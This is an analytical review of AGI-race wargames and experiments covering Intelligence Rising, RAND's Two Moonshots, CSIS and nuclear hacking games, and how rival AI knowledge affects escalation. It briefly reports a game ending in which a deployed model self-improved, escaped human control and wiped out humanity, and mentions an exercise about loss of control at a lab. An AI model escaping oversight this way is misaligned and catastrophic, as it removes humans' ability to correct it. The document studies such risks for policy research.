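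American elections made trust harder to maintain. The game holds one every two turns. The facilitator considers conditions such as unemployment and foreign interference, and then dice decide the result. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), that race conditions were "very sensitive" to changes of power in the United States. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, so the players' acting may have caused some of the disruption.

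After years of running the game, the facilitators came to think it was critical to guarantee the losing side's independence. Under this guarantee, Western countries would keep their governments and values if China built the most powerful AI first, and China would keep its own if it lost. This makes waiting, rather than attacking, worth more to the side that is behind, if it trusts the winner to keep the promise. To secure that trust, the rivals would have to build safeguards into the AI itself and let outsiders check that they were there, which would mean cooperating on some of their most sensitive national security work.

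### From a breakthrough to an attack

In "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from building radically transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government acting together with its companies. In the paper's example, China and Tencent learn from public research or cyber espionage that Alphabet is pursuing the technology. They launch a joint cyber operation to stop the work or, if that fails, to position themselves to steal the result.

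The recurring patterns suggest how such an attack typically develops:

1. During the early turns, governments build cyber power and spy on foreign companies. The companies race one another and neglect safety.
2. One company gets close to the final system. Its rivals learn this from a publication or from their spies.
3. The government that is behind fears for its independence, and no treaty protects it. It joins forces with its own company and attacks.
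4. If the attack succeeds, the leader loses time or its secrets. It may retaliate, including with military force.
5. Whoever can still build the system does so in a hurry, often with fewer researchers and damaged data centres, and rolls for safety.

Players of one online game reported that China began building cyber power in secret on the first turn, while the American team spent six years of game time leading talks on an agreement to stop most capabilities research. In the final draft, China's player left out a promise not to hack, and the American player signed without noticing.

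When China approached a decisive lead in cyber power, the American team told Alphabet that it would ignore research into autonomous cyber weapons, although this would break the agreement. Alphabet's player went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, which unlocked the chance to develop AGI. China bombarded Alphabet's headquarters in California and damaged its servers with cyberattacks. This left Alphabet with one die to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China still won through its cyber power and later deployed a safe system.

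Alphabet's player said afterwards that it had been a mistake to do the research openly. But the publication also revealed that a treaty had been broken, which gave China a justification for the attack that other countries found hard to dispute. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator said that the world would condone military force. The broken treaty and the facilitator's remark may have contributed to the attack as much as the publication did.

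The rules also gave China time to attack, because Alphabet still had to build AGI on a later turn after completing the research. Alphabet's player had thought that the research would be enough to win. The game's designers chose the length of this delay. In the real world, a laboratory might not announce a breakthrough until it had a working system, or might need years to turn the research into something useful, so a rival could have less time to attack or more.

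### Was publication or discovery more dangerous?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't break down attacks by how the runner-up learned of the leader's project. They mention public research and espionage in the same example, and their "quite a few" could mean eight games or twenty. Readers therefore can't tell whether rivals attacked more often after an announcement or after discovering a secret.

Some invented figures show why the missing count of undiscovered projects matters. Suppose leaders publish in 20 games and rivals attack in eight of them, or 40 per cent. In another 20 games, leaders hide their work. Spies find ten of these projects, and rivals attack in six of those ten games, or 60 per cent. Discovered secrets therefore provoke attacks more often than publication does. But the ten undiscovered projects provoke no attacks, so hiding leads to an attack in only six of the 20 games,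 or 30 per cent, and is safer for the leader than publishing.

If discovered projects are still attacked at the same rate, hiding becomes more dangerous than publishing once spies find more than two thirds of the secrets. The frequent thefts in Intelligence Rising suggest that many secrets came out, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many stayed hidden to the end. Without that number, even a full count of attacks would not show which policy was safer.

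A simple comparison of attack rates could also mislead. Teams with strong cyber power are better at both finding secrets and attacking, so attacks might follow discoveries partly because these teams make most of the discoveries. The facilitators also worry most about attacks when a rival's deployment is clearly imminent. If teams publish their early work and hide the last steps, spies will tend to uncover projects closer to completion, and rivals might then attack because time is short rather than because they resent the secrecy.

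The facilitators had much of the necessary information during the games because they resolved the secret actions themselves. In the early free-form version, Avin and colleagues also ended each session by revealing anything still hidden. But the forms cover only 17 games. If a third of those included an attack, there would be about six attacks to divide between publication and discovery, too few for a useful comparison.

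### How far the players and rules shaped the results

The three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, also helped design the game and wrote the paper with Saeri. They acknowledge that they may have pushed stories in particular directions, intentionally or not. They also exchanged lessons throughout, so their agreement on a pattern is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be.

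Most players came from circles that already took AI risk seriously. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many members of that movement work on these risks. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 34 took place in Europe or the United States and one in Singapore. Players there portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but the facilitators found many of them less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones.

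This background casts doubt on only some of the results. People who worry about AI should be more willing than most to delay an unsafe system, so it is striking that no team did. But a player who has heard that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world may attack when a real official, doubting that claim, would not. The selection of players could therefore make attacks by the runner-up look too likely, even if it also makes caution look more likely.

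The rules pushed players towards rivalry. The briefing for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, lists no shared victory for teams that cooperate. The paper calls the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is in effect another's loss. An American player in the game that ended with the attack on Alphabet regretted breaking the agreement. The player thought a rival's victory was better than everyone losing, but still felt pressure to help Alphabet win.

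Knowing that the game will end soon probably makes this worse. According to the briefing, the game lasts four to six rounds, and a team that cheats or attacks in the last one won't have to face rivals who no longer trust it. Real governments expect to deal with each other the following year, although a government that expects AGI to bring permanent domination might also feel that it is playing a last round.

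The designers also want players to leave worried. Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris session that TIME attended, hoped they would gain "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". That game ended in 2027, when a team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity. TIME notes that the designers built their expectation of fast and dangerous AI into the rules, so an ending like this can't be evidence for that expectation.

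### Later versions of the game

In 2023, the designers added a policy tree based on newer research into how governments might regulate the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with this feature out of their analysis. The tree could affect disclosure, because players in the earlier games rarely made audits of AI laboratories a priority and often struggled to think of good policies. If the tree's ready-made list of policies led more teams to choose inspections, their rivals might have less to fear from secret work, but the runner-up could also learn from inspections how far behind it was.

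The teams have also changed, and by March 2025 they included companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios. The published findings come mostly from games with older, larger companies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that their game gave start-ups too small a role.

CSER has promised a series of academic papers based on player surveys, observation and facilitators' assessments, but results from the policy-tree games do not appear to have come out by December 2026. The charity that runs Intelligence Rising has meanwhile worked on other subjects, including Science 2030, a role-playing game about AI in scientific research that it helped to present in June 2026 at an event listed as SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026).

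## How did players acting as a government respond to news of an AI breakthrough?

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players argue about whether to believe news of an AI breakthrough, which the designers have written, and what to tell the president. They have no breakthrough of their own to announce or hide.

Before applying the method to AGI, RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation. It then put national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through an invented crisis over attacks on information systems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Girven counts 52 sessions of the AGI version in about a year, across nine scenarios, including one named Cyber Surprise. Sessions lasted two hours and totaled more than 1,400 player hours, an average of about 13 people per session.

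Besides the two briefings, participants receive possible courses of action, presented as the work of their staffs. The role-playing is light, so someone playing the treasury secretary, for instance, speaks for the department's interests but needn't imitate any real holder of the office. After the second briefing, the facilitator asks everyone to look back at their earlier advice, and some groups also discuss what the government should have done before the crisis began.

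Smith and colleagues explain that RAND analysts then search the notes for the judgments on which the discussion depended, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans they thought the government should write in advance. This choice of topics shapes the results. A group facing alarming and incomplete news will nearly always want better information, so it is unsurprising when a RAND report finds that participants wanted the means to get it. The findings about what made participants disagree are more useful.

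### Two Moonshots

Predd and colleagues write that in the Two Moonshots scenario, the first news of China's 12-month programme to reach AGI comes from US intelligence, which has learned of a decision by the Chinese Communist Party. Girven, in a later one-line summary, writes that China announces the programme. The original report is the better guide because it describes the scenario in more detail.

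How Washington learns of a Chinese programme affects what the exercise can show about disclosure. If spies discover the programme, Beijing may not know that Washington knows, and the president can keep the discovery secret, publish it, or raise it privately with Chinese leaders. If China announces it, American companies, allies and Congress all hear at the same moment, in words Beijing has chosen. Participants in Two Moonshots were reacting to a discovered secret. The only disclosure in the scenario is an American company's claim to have reached AGI, which it makes to its own government to get help.

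Participants also never hear that a rival has made a breakthrough. China has only a plan and a budget, while the system that may be AGI belongs to an American company. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how a government that is behind would react to learning that the leader had won. It is better evidence of how a government that may be ahead reacts to a rival's ambitions and to a claim of a breakthrough from its own side.

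The order of the news probably mattered too. Participants had already spent half the session on the threat from China when they heard from the company, so helping an American developer may have looked more urgent than it otherwise would have. Second briefings in this format usually make the crisis worse. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, for example, the second briefing introduces an equally capable model with few safeguards. All six groups heard the Two Moonshots news in the same order, so nobody can separate the effect of the company's claim from the effect of the earlier worry about China.

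### Was it true?

In both halves of the exercise, participants found that they had to judge technical claims before they could give advice. The Chinese news implied that AGI could be built in 12 months. A 12-month programme to build it is frightening only if that is true, and American spies might be right that the Party had approved the money yet not know whether the project would work.

The company explicitly claimed that its system had crossed a performance threshold and that doing so amounted to AGI. Government scientists could check the performance by rerunning the tests, but more testing wouldn't settle whether the threshold was the right one, because people disagree about what AGI means.

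Two participants could trust the same intelligence and still disagree about the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that one sees a 90 per cent chance that the Chinese programme is real, a 20 per cent chance that a real programme would succeed in time, and a 50 per cent chance that success would give China a lasting advantage. Multiplying these gives a 9 per cent chance that the programme gives China that advantage. A colleague who agrees on the first figure but puts the other two at 60 and 80 per cent arrives at 43 per cent. More spying on the Party's decisions would do little to resolve their disagreement, which is about whether the technology would work in time and how much advantage it would bring.

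The US government may not have enough people who can settle such a disagreement. CNAS (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, finds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and that the government is trying to catch up. Companies have voluntarily committed to sharing information with the government, but the think tank expects that these commitments will not be enough as companies come to have more to lose from openness.

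This puts officials in an awkward position in both halves of Two Moonshots. They would need the company's help to judge its claim, but the company wants government support and so has a reason to make its system sound impressive. Its competitors could also advise, but they would have a reason to play the result down. The best-informed US advisers on the Chinese timetable would come from the same industry, and many of their companies would gain if the government became alarmed and paid to speed up the race.

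A company can also misjudge its lead without exaggerating it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Chinese company DeepSeek then became the first laboratory outside the United States to replicate OpenAI's advance in reasoning, which called that estimate into question. OpenAI knew how good its own models were but could only estimate what others had, so a government that wants to know the size of a lead also needs good information about competitors from another source.

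CNAS (2026) recommends that the United States develop ways to track both the inputs to AGI, such as computer chips and electricity, and the performance of the most advanced systems. Tracking inputs could show whether China was really spending anything close to $200 billion, but not whether the money would lead to AGI. Performance tests would help more with the American company, since officials could ask for access to its system. For a Chinese system, they would have to rely on whatever Beijing chose to demonstrate or spies managed to steal.

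Players may also have been more ready to believe the news than real officials would be. Officials who receive many warnings learn that most are false alarms, while players know that somebody built a two-hour exercise around this one and may reasonably assume it has some substance. Players still questioned the claims, which suggests that real officials would question them at least as much.

### Would first place last?

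If participants accepted that AGI might be close, their advice depended on whether they thought the first country to reach it would gain a durable first-mover advantage, meaning a lead that other countries couldn't close. This is weaker than a decisive advantage, because a country could stay ahead for decades without being able to impose its will on everyone else.

The participants who believed in such an advantage recommended a more aggressive response. This could include speeding up American developers or holding back Chinese ones, and didn't necessarily mean an attack. Predd and colleagues found that this belief also influenced how seriously participants took options that would help American AI but damage stability between the United States and China.

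Suppose that China reaches AGI first and that the United States loses 10 units of security for every year it is behind. A measure to prevent this carries a one in ten chance of a war in which the United States would lose 1,000 units, so the expected loss from war is 100. If American companies would catch up in a year, the measure is not worth taking, because China's lead would lead to a loss of only 10 units. If they would take 30 years, the loss would be 300, and the measure starts to look reasonable if it has a better than one in three chance of preventing that loss. Participants who agree about how dangerous the measure is can therefore disagree about whether to take it if they disagree about how long the lead would last.

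Participants also disagreed about safety. Some worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threats to humanity, and they wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Others put the safety risks first and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China, an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance. In terms of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the first group acted as if enmity were high, so that a Chinese victory was nearly as bad as a disaster, while the second group acted as if enmity were low.

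Someone who expects the winner's advantage to be permanent, and also expects a hurried AGI to escape control, has a strong reason to race and a strong reason to stop. The key findings don't show how such participants resolved this conflict, or whether their beliefs came before their advice. A person who already wanted to confront China might find a permanent advantage easier to believe in, and a person playing the secretary of defence has reason to stress the military danger whatever they privately think. Running the exercise with more groups wouldn't remove the influence of the role, because someone would play the secretary of defence each time.

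Participants wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last and what long-term benefits AGI might bring. That would be much harder than checking a test result. The answers would depend on how fast rivals could copy the system, how quickly companies and armed forces could put it to use, and whether the first AGI would help its owner build the next one sooner. Nobody can observe these things before AGI exists, so an official judgment would probably have to rest on the same kind of argument participants were already having.

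The US government could instead try to shorten any Chinese lead. CNAS recommends that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. If officials were confident they could copy a Chinese system within six months, they would have less reason to take great risks to stop China from building it. One drawback is that preparing to steal a system looks much like preparing to sabotage it. Both require hackers to get inside the laboratory's network beforehand, and a Chinese security team that found them couldn't be sure which they intended.

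Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the US government should focus on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and on keeping as many options open as possible. Their strategy isn't a plan for winning the race or slowing it down, so a committee like the one in Two Moonshots could adopt it without first agreeing on whether the advantage would last. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the Robot Insurgency scenario similarly looked for measures that would make sense whoever had carried out the cyberattack. But a participant who is convinced that second place is permanent may see losing the race as the disaster to avoid, and the committee would then have to return to the question of whether the advantage would last.

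### How long did they have?

Recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought was left to respond, and Predd and colleagues found that this depended on how each participant defined AGI. If AGI means a system that matches skilled people at most intellectual tasks, a government might have years before companies and armies put it to full use, but it might have weeks if AGI means a system that can quickly make itself far more capable than people. Two participants could therefore agree on everything the company's tests had shown and still disagree about whether there was an emergency.

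Time matters so much because checking a claim takes some of it. Suppose that officials are considering an emergency measure worth 60 if the claim is true, which would cost 40 if the claim is false. They can act now, or first spend three months on a check that gives a certain answer. The measure loses value in proportion to the time used up. If p is the chance they give to the claim and T is the number of months they have, acting now is worth

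60p − 40(1 − p),

and checking first is worth

60p(1 − 3/T).

| Chance given to the claim (p) | Act now | Check first, with 12 months left | Check first, with 6 months left | Check first, with 4 months left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −10 | 13.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 22.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 36 | 24 | 12 |

The sceptic in the top row checks first whenever more than three months are left. The believer in the bottom row acts immediately, even with a year left. Only the undecided official changes course between these deadlines, switching from checking to acting when less than four and a half months are left. An intelligence report with a short deadline would therefore most influence the people who are least sure whether it is true.

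The size of the loss from a mistake also matters. Sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival's data centres because of a false claim could easily mean a loss of 100 instead of 40. In that case, even the believer should check first when there are 12 months left, because acting now is worth only 28. With six months left, the believer would still act at once. A cautious government might therefore approve money for its own laboratories on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before acting against China's.

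Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a response so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. This is risky because when several departments have to approve a decision, each can point out that the intelligence is thin or that the company has oversold its product. Without these checks, a government that thinks time is short is less likely to find out that it has more time than it thought.

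The 12-month deadline, which the designers chose, may have created much of the urgency. If the intelligence had described a five-year programme, some participants would presumably have asked for more study. The format also rushes people. A group of 13 that spends 15 minutes of each hour on the briefing has about three and a half minutes of discussion per person, and it can't commission a study and meet again in a month. Real crisis meetings can be just as rushed, but officials usually hold more of them than the two in the exercise.

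### What would Beijing have noticed?

Much of the discussion in Two Moonshots was about removing obstacles that slow American AI companies. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw ways to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

Several of these measures would be hard to hide, even though the intelligence about China that prompted them was secret. Chinese analysts would be able to see a sudden rush of public money into data centres and emergency permits for power stations. Beijing might conclude that an American company was close to AGI, which may be true in the scenario, or that Washington had a spy inside the Chinese programme. In either case, it might speed up its own work.

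Sharing classified data would be less visible but would make a theft more damaging, because a spy who stole the resulting system might also benefit from American intelligence archives. Participants who wanted to help the company quickly would also have had to decide whether to secure it first, though some thought they didn't have time.

Participants wanted a framework for the government and AI companies to work together as the technology becomes more powerful. The script made this easier than it might be in practice, because the company came to Washington voluntarily. In Intelligence Rising, American companies often hid their work from their own government, so a president might first hear about a domestic breakthrough from a newspaper or a foreign intelligence service. A framework that depends on companies volunteering their results would be least useful when they hide their work.

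### When someone plays the other side

Nobody played China in these sessions, so participants never found out whether Beijing would accept an entente or retaliate against countermeasures. Both options probably looked less risky than they would have if someone had played China. A participant who had just watched an agreement collapse or a rival retaliate in Intelligence Rising might have advised the imaginary president differently.

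The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise in Washington that included Chinese players. Others played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later reports suggested foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI.

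The teams struggled with how to verify this intelligence and what response would be proportionate. The institute doesn't describe how they tried to check the Chinese discovery, whether they came to believe it, or what the Chinese players did. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. The exercise supports the finding from Two Moonshots that verification is a problem, but doesn't show how to solve it.

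Mixing the possible Chinese discovery with an accident and foreign interference makes the scenario more realistic in one respect. Real news of a breakthrough may well arrive during another crisis, and officials would have to work out whether the events were connected. The mix also makes the results harder to interpret, because a team that recommended a strong response to the interference might have done so without any news about AGI.

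An AI agent played China in the cyber exercise behind *Red Kraken*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The agent began by disrupting the contractors that the US military relies on for logistics. When the American side tried to defend a wide range of targets, the agent responded by attacking undefended logistics software, and moved from disrupting systems to corrupting the information that people used to make decisions.

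Although that exercise wasn't about a breakthrough, the agent changed tactics during it, which can't happen with two briefings written in advance. If Two Moonshots used a similar agent, a group that recommended a crash programme could see whether the Chinese side noticed and how it responded. The result would be a language model's guess about Beijing, with the biases that League and Dawson warn about, but it might still expose a plan that works only if the other side does nothing.

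CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. An exercise with only American players, as in RAND's format, could show what evidence officials would demand before intervening and how short a deadline would make them drop that demand. To learn whether the intervention would succeed or start a war, the organisers would need capable players on the Chinese side who were free to hide, exaggerate or prove their progress.

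## Does knowing how advanced a rival's AI is make players more cautious or more aggressive?

RAND gave every group in Two Moonshots the same news, and teams in Intelligence Rising chose what to reveal. Neither design can show how the same players would have behaved if they had known more or less about their rival. A few other games come closer to an experiment because their designers varied the information players received and kept the rest of the crisis the same. Those games are about military AI or hacking rather than a race to AGI.

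Learning about a rival's breakthrough can affect players in three ways that are easy to confuse. They may react to being sure that the rival is strong, to being unsure whether it is, or to discovering that it hid its strength, which may lead them to doubt its intentions or wonder what else it is hiding. A spy's vague report of a secret laboratory could have all three effects at once.

Each effect needs its own comparison. To measure how knowing a rival's level affects players, designers would tell one group that the rival is ahead and another that it isn't. To measure the effect of discovering that a rival hid a capability, they would have one group learn of the capability from the rival and the other learn of it from spies. The effect of uncertainty is harder to isolate. If one group hears that the rival's AI is as good as its own and another hears nothing, some of the uninformed players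 may assume that the rival is ahead and attack for that reason rather than because they are unsure.

### When the rival's AI was a mystery

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises that the think tank's Futures Lab ran in early 2023. All 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their beliefs about real ones.

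CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which met in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but different intelligence about Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and security agencies, and that the two sides' AI was balanced. The other knew that Purple had such AI, but not how much Purple relied on it.

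CSIS had also written all of Purple's moves in advance, though the players didn't know this. In the first round, Purple put pressure on Orange, and each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Each option was graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory it was. In the second round, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it hit Green's own satellites, early-warning radars, airfields and ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the last two rounds, players chose a military response, picked a part of Purple's military network to attack and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

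| Round | Response | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Choices at level 1, the mildest | 10 | 4 | No, across all six levels |
| 1 | Choices at level 3 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | No, across all six levels |
| 2 and 3 | Preferred target | Data processing and decision-making | Weapons | No |
| 2 and 3 | Rated risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
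| 3 | Military response | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, still not nuclear | Yes |

In the third round, players who didn't know how Purple used AI argued that a hard conventional strike would prevent a larger war. They wanted to make up for their poor intelligence on Purple with a stronger response. Players who knew about Purple's AI kept their strikes limited and hoped to leave Purple a way out.

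CSIS concludes that knowledge of the rival's AI had no observable effect on overall strategy, but 29 players are too few to rule one out. If they split evenly, each group had 14 or 15. The study would then have had a four in five chance of detecting an effect only if the information changed the share of players making some choice from about 25 per cent to 75 per cent. It would probably have missed a smaller effect, which could still matter a great deal in a real crisis.

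The one significant result is also fragile. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If the information had no effect and the tests were independent, six tests at the usual 5 per cent cut-off would produce at least one significant result about 26 per cent of the time. The players in each room also talked to one another, so one persuasive player could have changed several answers that CSIS counted separately.

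Players' first-round comments give a more mixed picture of uncertainty. Those who didn't understand Purple's AI wanted more diplomacy and thought both sides would be safer if each understood what the other had. But they also chose more mid-level responses to test Purple's capabilities and resolve. Both groups wanted more surveillance of the region, and some players worried that Purple's AI might mistake the surveillance for preparations for war. Uncertainty could therefore make players both more willing to talk and more likely to alarm the rival.

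The study offers little evidence about what happens when a government learns that it is behind. The informed players knew that their rival's AI was no better than their own, which was reassuring. CSIS suggests that later games should include a rival with more AI and one with none. Until someone runs those games, the third-round result supports only the claim that not knowing how advanced a rival's AI is may provoke stronger attacks than knowing it is equal.

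### A secret way to disable the rival's nuclear weapons

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a much larger game for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included naval officers, nuclear experts, Silicon Valley technologists and students. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first had an exploit, a secret way to hack the network through which the neighbour's leaders would order a nuclear launch. The second heard from their spies that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The third was in both positions, and the fourth in neither. According to the handouts, which described both exploits in nearly the same words, an attack would probably work, would stop nuclear launches for an unknown time and would be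 hard to trace at first. Nobody knew how long the access would last.

Teams wrote a plan for each of two scenarios. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took control of a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

| What the team had | Used its exploit, scenario 1 | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used its exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
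| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit only | 45% | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half as often | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | – | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | – | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and with fewer than 30 teams in each condition, the differences in nuclear alert could easily be chance. The nuclear attacks in the second scenario are stronger evidence. The percentages suggest that about nine teams launched them, all of which had the exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine would have it would be below one in 500. But the gap between 21 and 11 per cent is only about three teams, so it is weak evidence that feeling vulnerable restrained teams that could also attack.

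The exploit seems to have encouraged other attacks. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 20 planned to use the exploit, 19 planned to combine hacking with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to do it without hacking. Players also thought hacking was less escalatory than bombing because it was harder to see and trace. That assumption is risky when the target is a nuclear launch system, because a government that suddenly loses contact with its missiles may think a nuclear attack has begun.

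Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. They point out that players trusted their own exploit but often thought they could fix their own vulnerability, although the handout said it was unclear how. But the handout also told players that their exploit would probably work, so many may simply have believed it. Better evidence of overconfidence is that, in the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams that received no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

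### Did the vulnerable teams panic?

The vulnerable teams did not use their nuclear weapons first, although many strategists expect a government that fears losing such weapons to do so. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work.

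Schneider and colleagues read this as evidence that uncertainty leads to restraint, but their design can't separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of knowledge. The vulnerable teams had heard that a powerful weapon probably existed, while the comparison teams had heard that it didn't. The vulnerable teams may have held back because they were unsure whether their own missiles would launch, or because they were fairly sure the enemy could stop them.

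This may also explain why the results seem to conflict with those from CSIS. Players who didn't understand Purple's AI had no reason to think their own conventional forces would fail, so they could respond to uncertainty by attacking harder. In the nuclear game, a vulnerable team doubted the weapons it would need for a first strike. Neither study found that fear of a rival's technology led players to use nuclear weapons, but the CSIS players chose heavier conventional attacks when they knew less about Purple's AI.

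Reluctance to fire nuclear weapons also didn't always make a crisis safer. Some vulnerable teams authorised lower-ranking commanders to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the decision, to protect their ability to retaliate. One told its commanders to retaliate even if the neighbour had only hacked the launch network. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war without the cabinet deciding to.

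The vulnerability condition is the closest these games come to having players discover a rival's secret, since they learned from spies about a weapon that the neighbour hadn't announced. But no team heard about the same weapon from the neighbour itself, so we can't tell whether the concealment mattered. The game also doesn't test the suspicion of Intelligence Rising's facilitators that hidden cyber power is especially destabilising.

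### Did anyone reveal the weapon?

Players mostly planned to use the exploit rather than announce it, and several wanted to keep the attack covert. One team wanted to stay "undercover" while showing that it could defend itself, which is hard to do if the neighbour never learns who attacked it. Another planned to hack the launch network, then tell the neighbour what it had done and give it three hours to withdraw. This team would disclose the attack, but only after carrying it out and as part of a threat.

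Some teams were more willing to announce how they would retaliate than to reveal an exploit. The team that gave its commanders permission to launch planned to tell the neighbour about it. Another planned to announce publicly that every nuclear site, including its submarines, could fire without orders from the top if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Announcing automatic retaliation gives a neighbour a new reason not to attack, while revealing an exploit lets it look for the flaw and close it. The planned disclosures were meant to frighten the other side, and none offered reassurance by revealing a strength and accepting limits on it.

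The game also couldn't show how a rival would respond to any of this. Nobody played the neighbour, and the second scenario didn't depend on what a team had done in the first. So a team that gave away its secret wouldn't have found out whether the neighbour would back down, repair its network or launch its missiles before losing control of them.

### Is a secret AI lead like a secret exploit?

Like a government with a secret cyber exploit, a government with a secret AI lead would have reasons to keep it hidden, and might become too confident about what the lead would do in a war. The two cases are most alike if the government has already used its AI to find a way into the rival's military networks, because it would then have both an AI lead and an exploit.

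An exploit and an AI lead create different time pressures, though. A routine software update could close an exploit at any time, so its owner has a reason to use it soon. Schneider and colleagues cite an argument by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay that such short-lived access tempts a state to combine hacking with other military threats before it loses the access. An AI lead may instead grow each month, which would give the runner-up, rather than the leader, a reason to act soon. The high rates of attack by teams with an exploit may therefore exaggerate how aggressive an AI leader would be, and the calm of the vulnerable teams may be a poor guide to how a rival that expects to fall further behind would act.

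An exploit is also ready to use, while an AI breakthrough may take years to turn into weapons. The game made its exploit unusually decisive. Schneider and colleagues concede that a single hack could probably not cut off a country's nuclear forces unless its command network were highly centralised and had few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* likewise argues that a network's structure determines whether such an attack is feasible. A rival's leaders would be in the position of the game's vulnerable teams only if they believed an AI breakthrough could defeat their backups.

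### Newer games and an auction

In autumn 2025, the Hoover Institution at Stanford ran a US–China crisis game in which AI was central. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing a vice chair of China's Central Military Commission during a standoff over Taiwan. A naval commander asked to switch on a new AI system that could coordinate the defences of several ships. It had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group agreed on the condition that a human give the final order to fire. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American service members, which brought the two countries close to war.

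Every group kept a human in control, however dangerous the crisis became. This is evidence about how far players trust their own side's AI, but the players weren't responding to news of American AI. Earlier work from the same circle of researchers has a similar focus. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) asked players how best to use a new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan, and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared expert players with language models.

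James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Keating, expects knowledge of a rival's strength to be dangerous. He suggests that if better AI let the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. The vulnerable teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* are evidence for the opposite view, but Acton's case differs from theirs because Chinese leaders would be losing a conventional war while their nuclear weapons still worked.

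No study published by December 2026 appears to have randomly assigned players to AI crises with an announced, hidden or leaked breakthrough. Payne varied the type of crisis that AI models faced, but not what each side knew about the other's technology. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls on governments and funders to support more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear crises.

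In the closest recent experiment, Ferraz and Houf's *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (2026), 1,395 people bid in an online auction for a prize of 100 points against another person or an AI. Both bidders paid their final bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize. Someone who had bid 95 against a rival's 100 would lose 95 by giving up but only 5 by raising to 105 and winning, so bids could climb well past the value of the prize.

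Ferraz and Houf varied what they told people about the opponent independently of who the opponent was, and never lied to them. When people were told nothing and faced a human, the median price was 56.2 points. Being told that the opponent was, or might be, an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 15.8). Being told that the opponent was, or might be, human raised it by 6.7 points. Describing the opponent only as "an AI" had no detectable effect.

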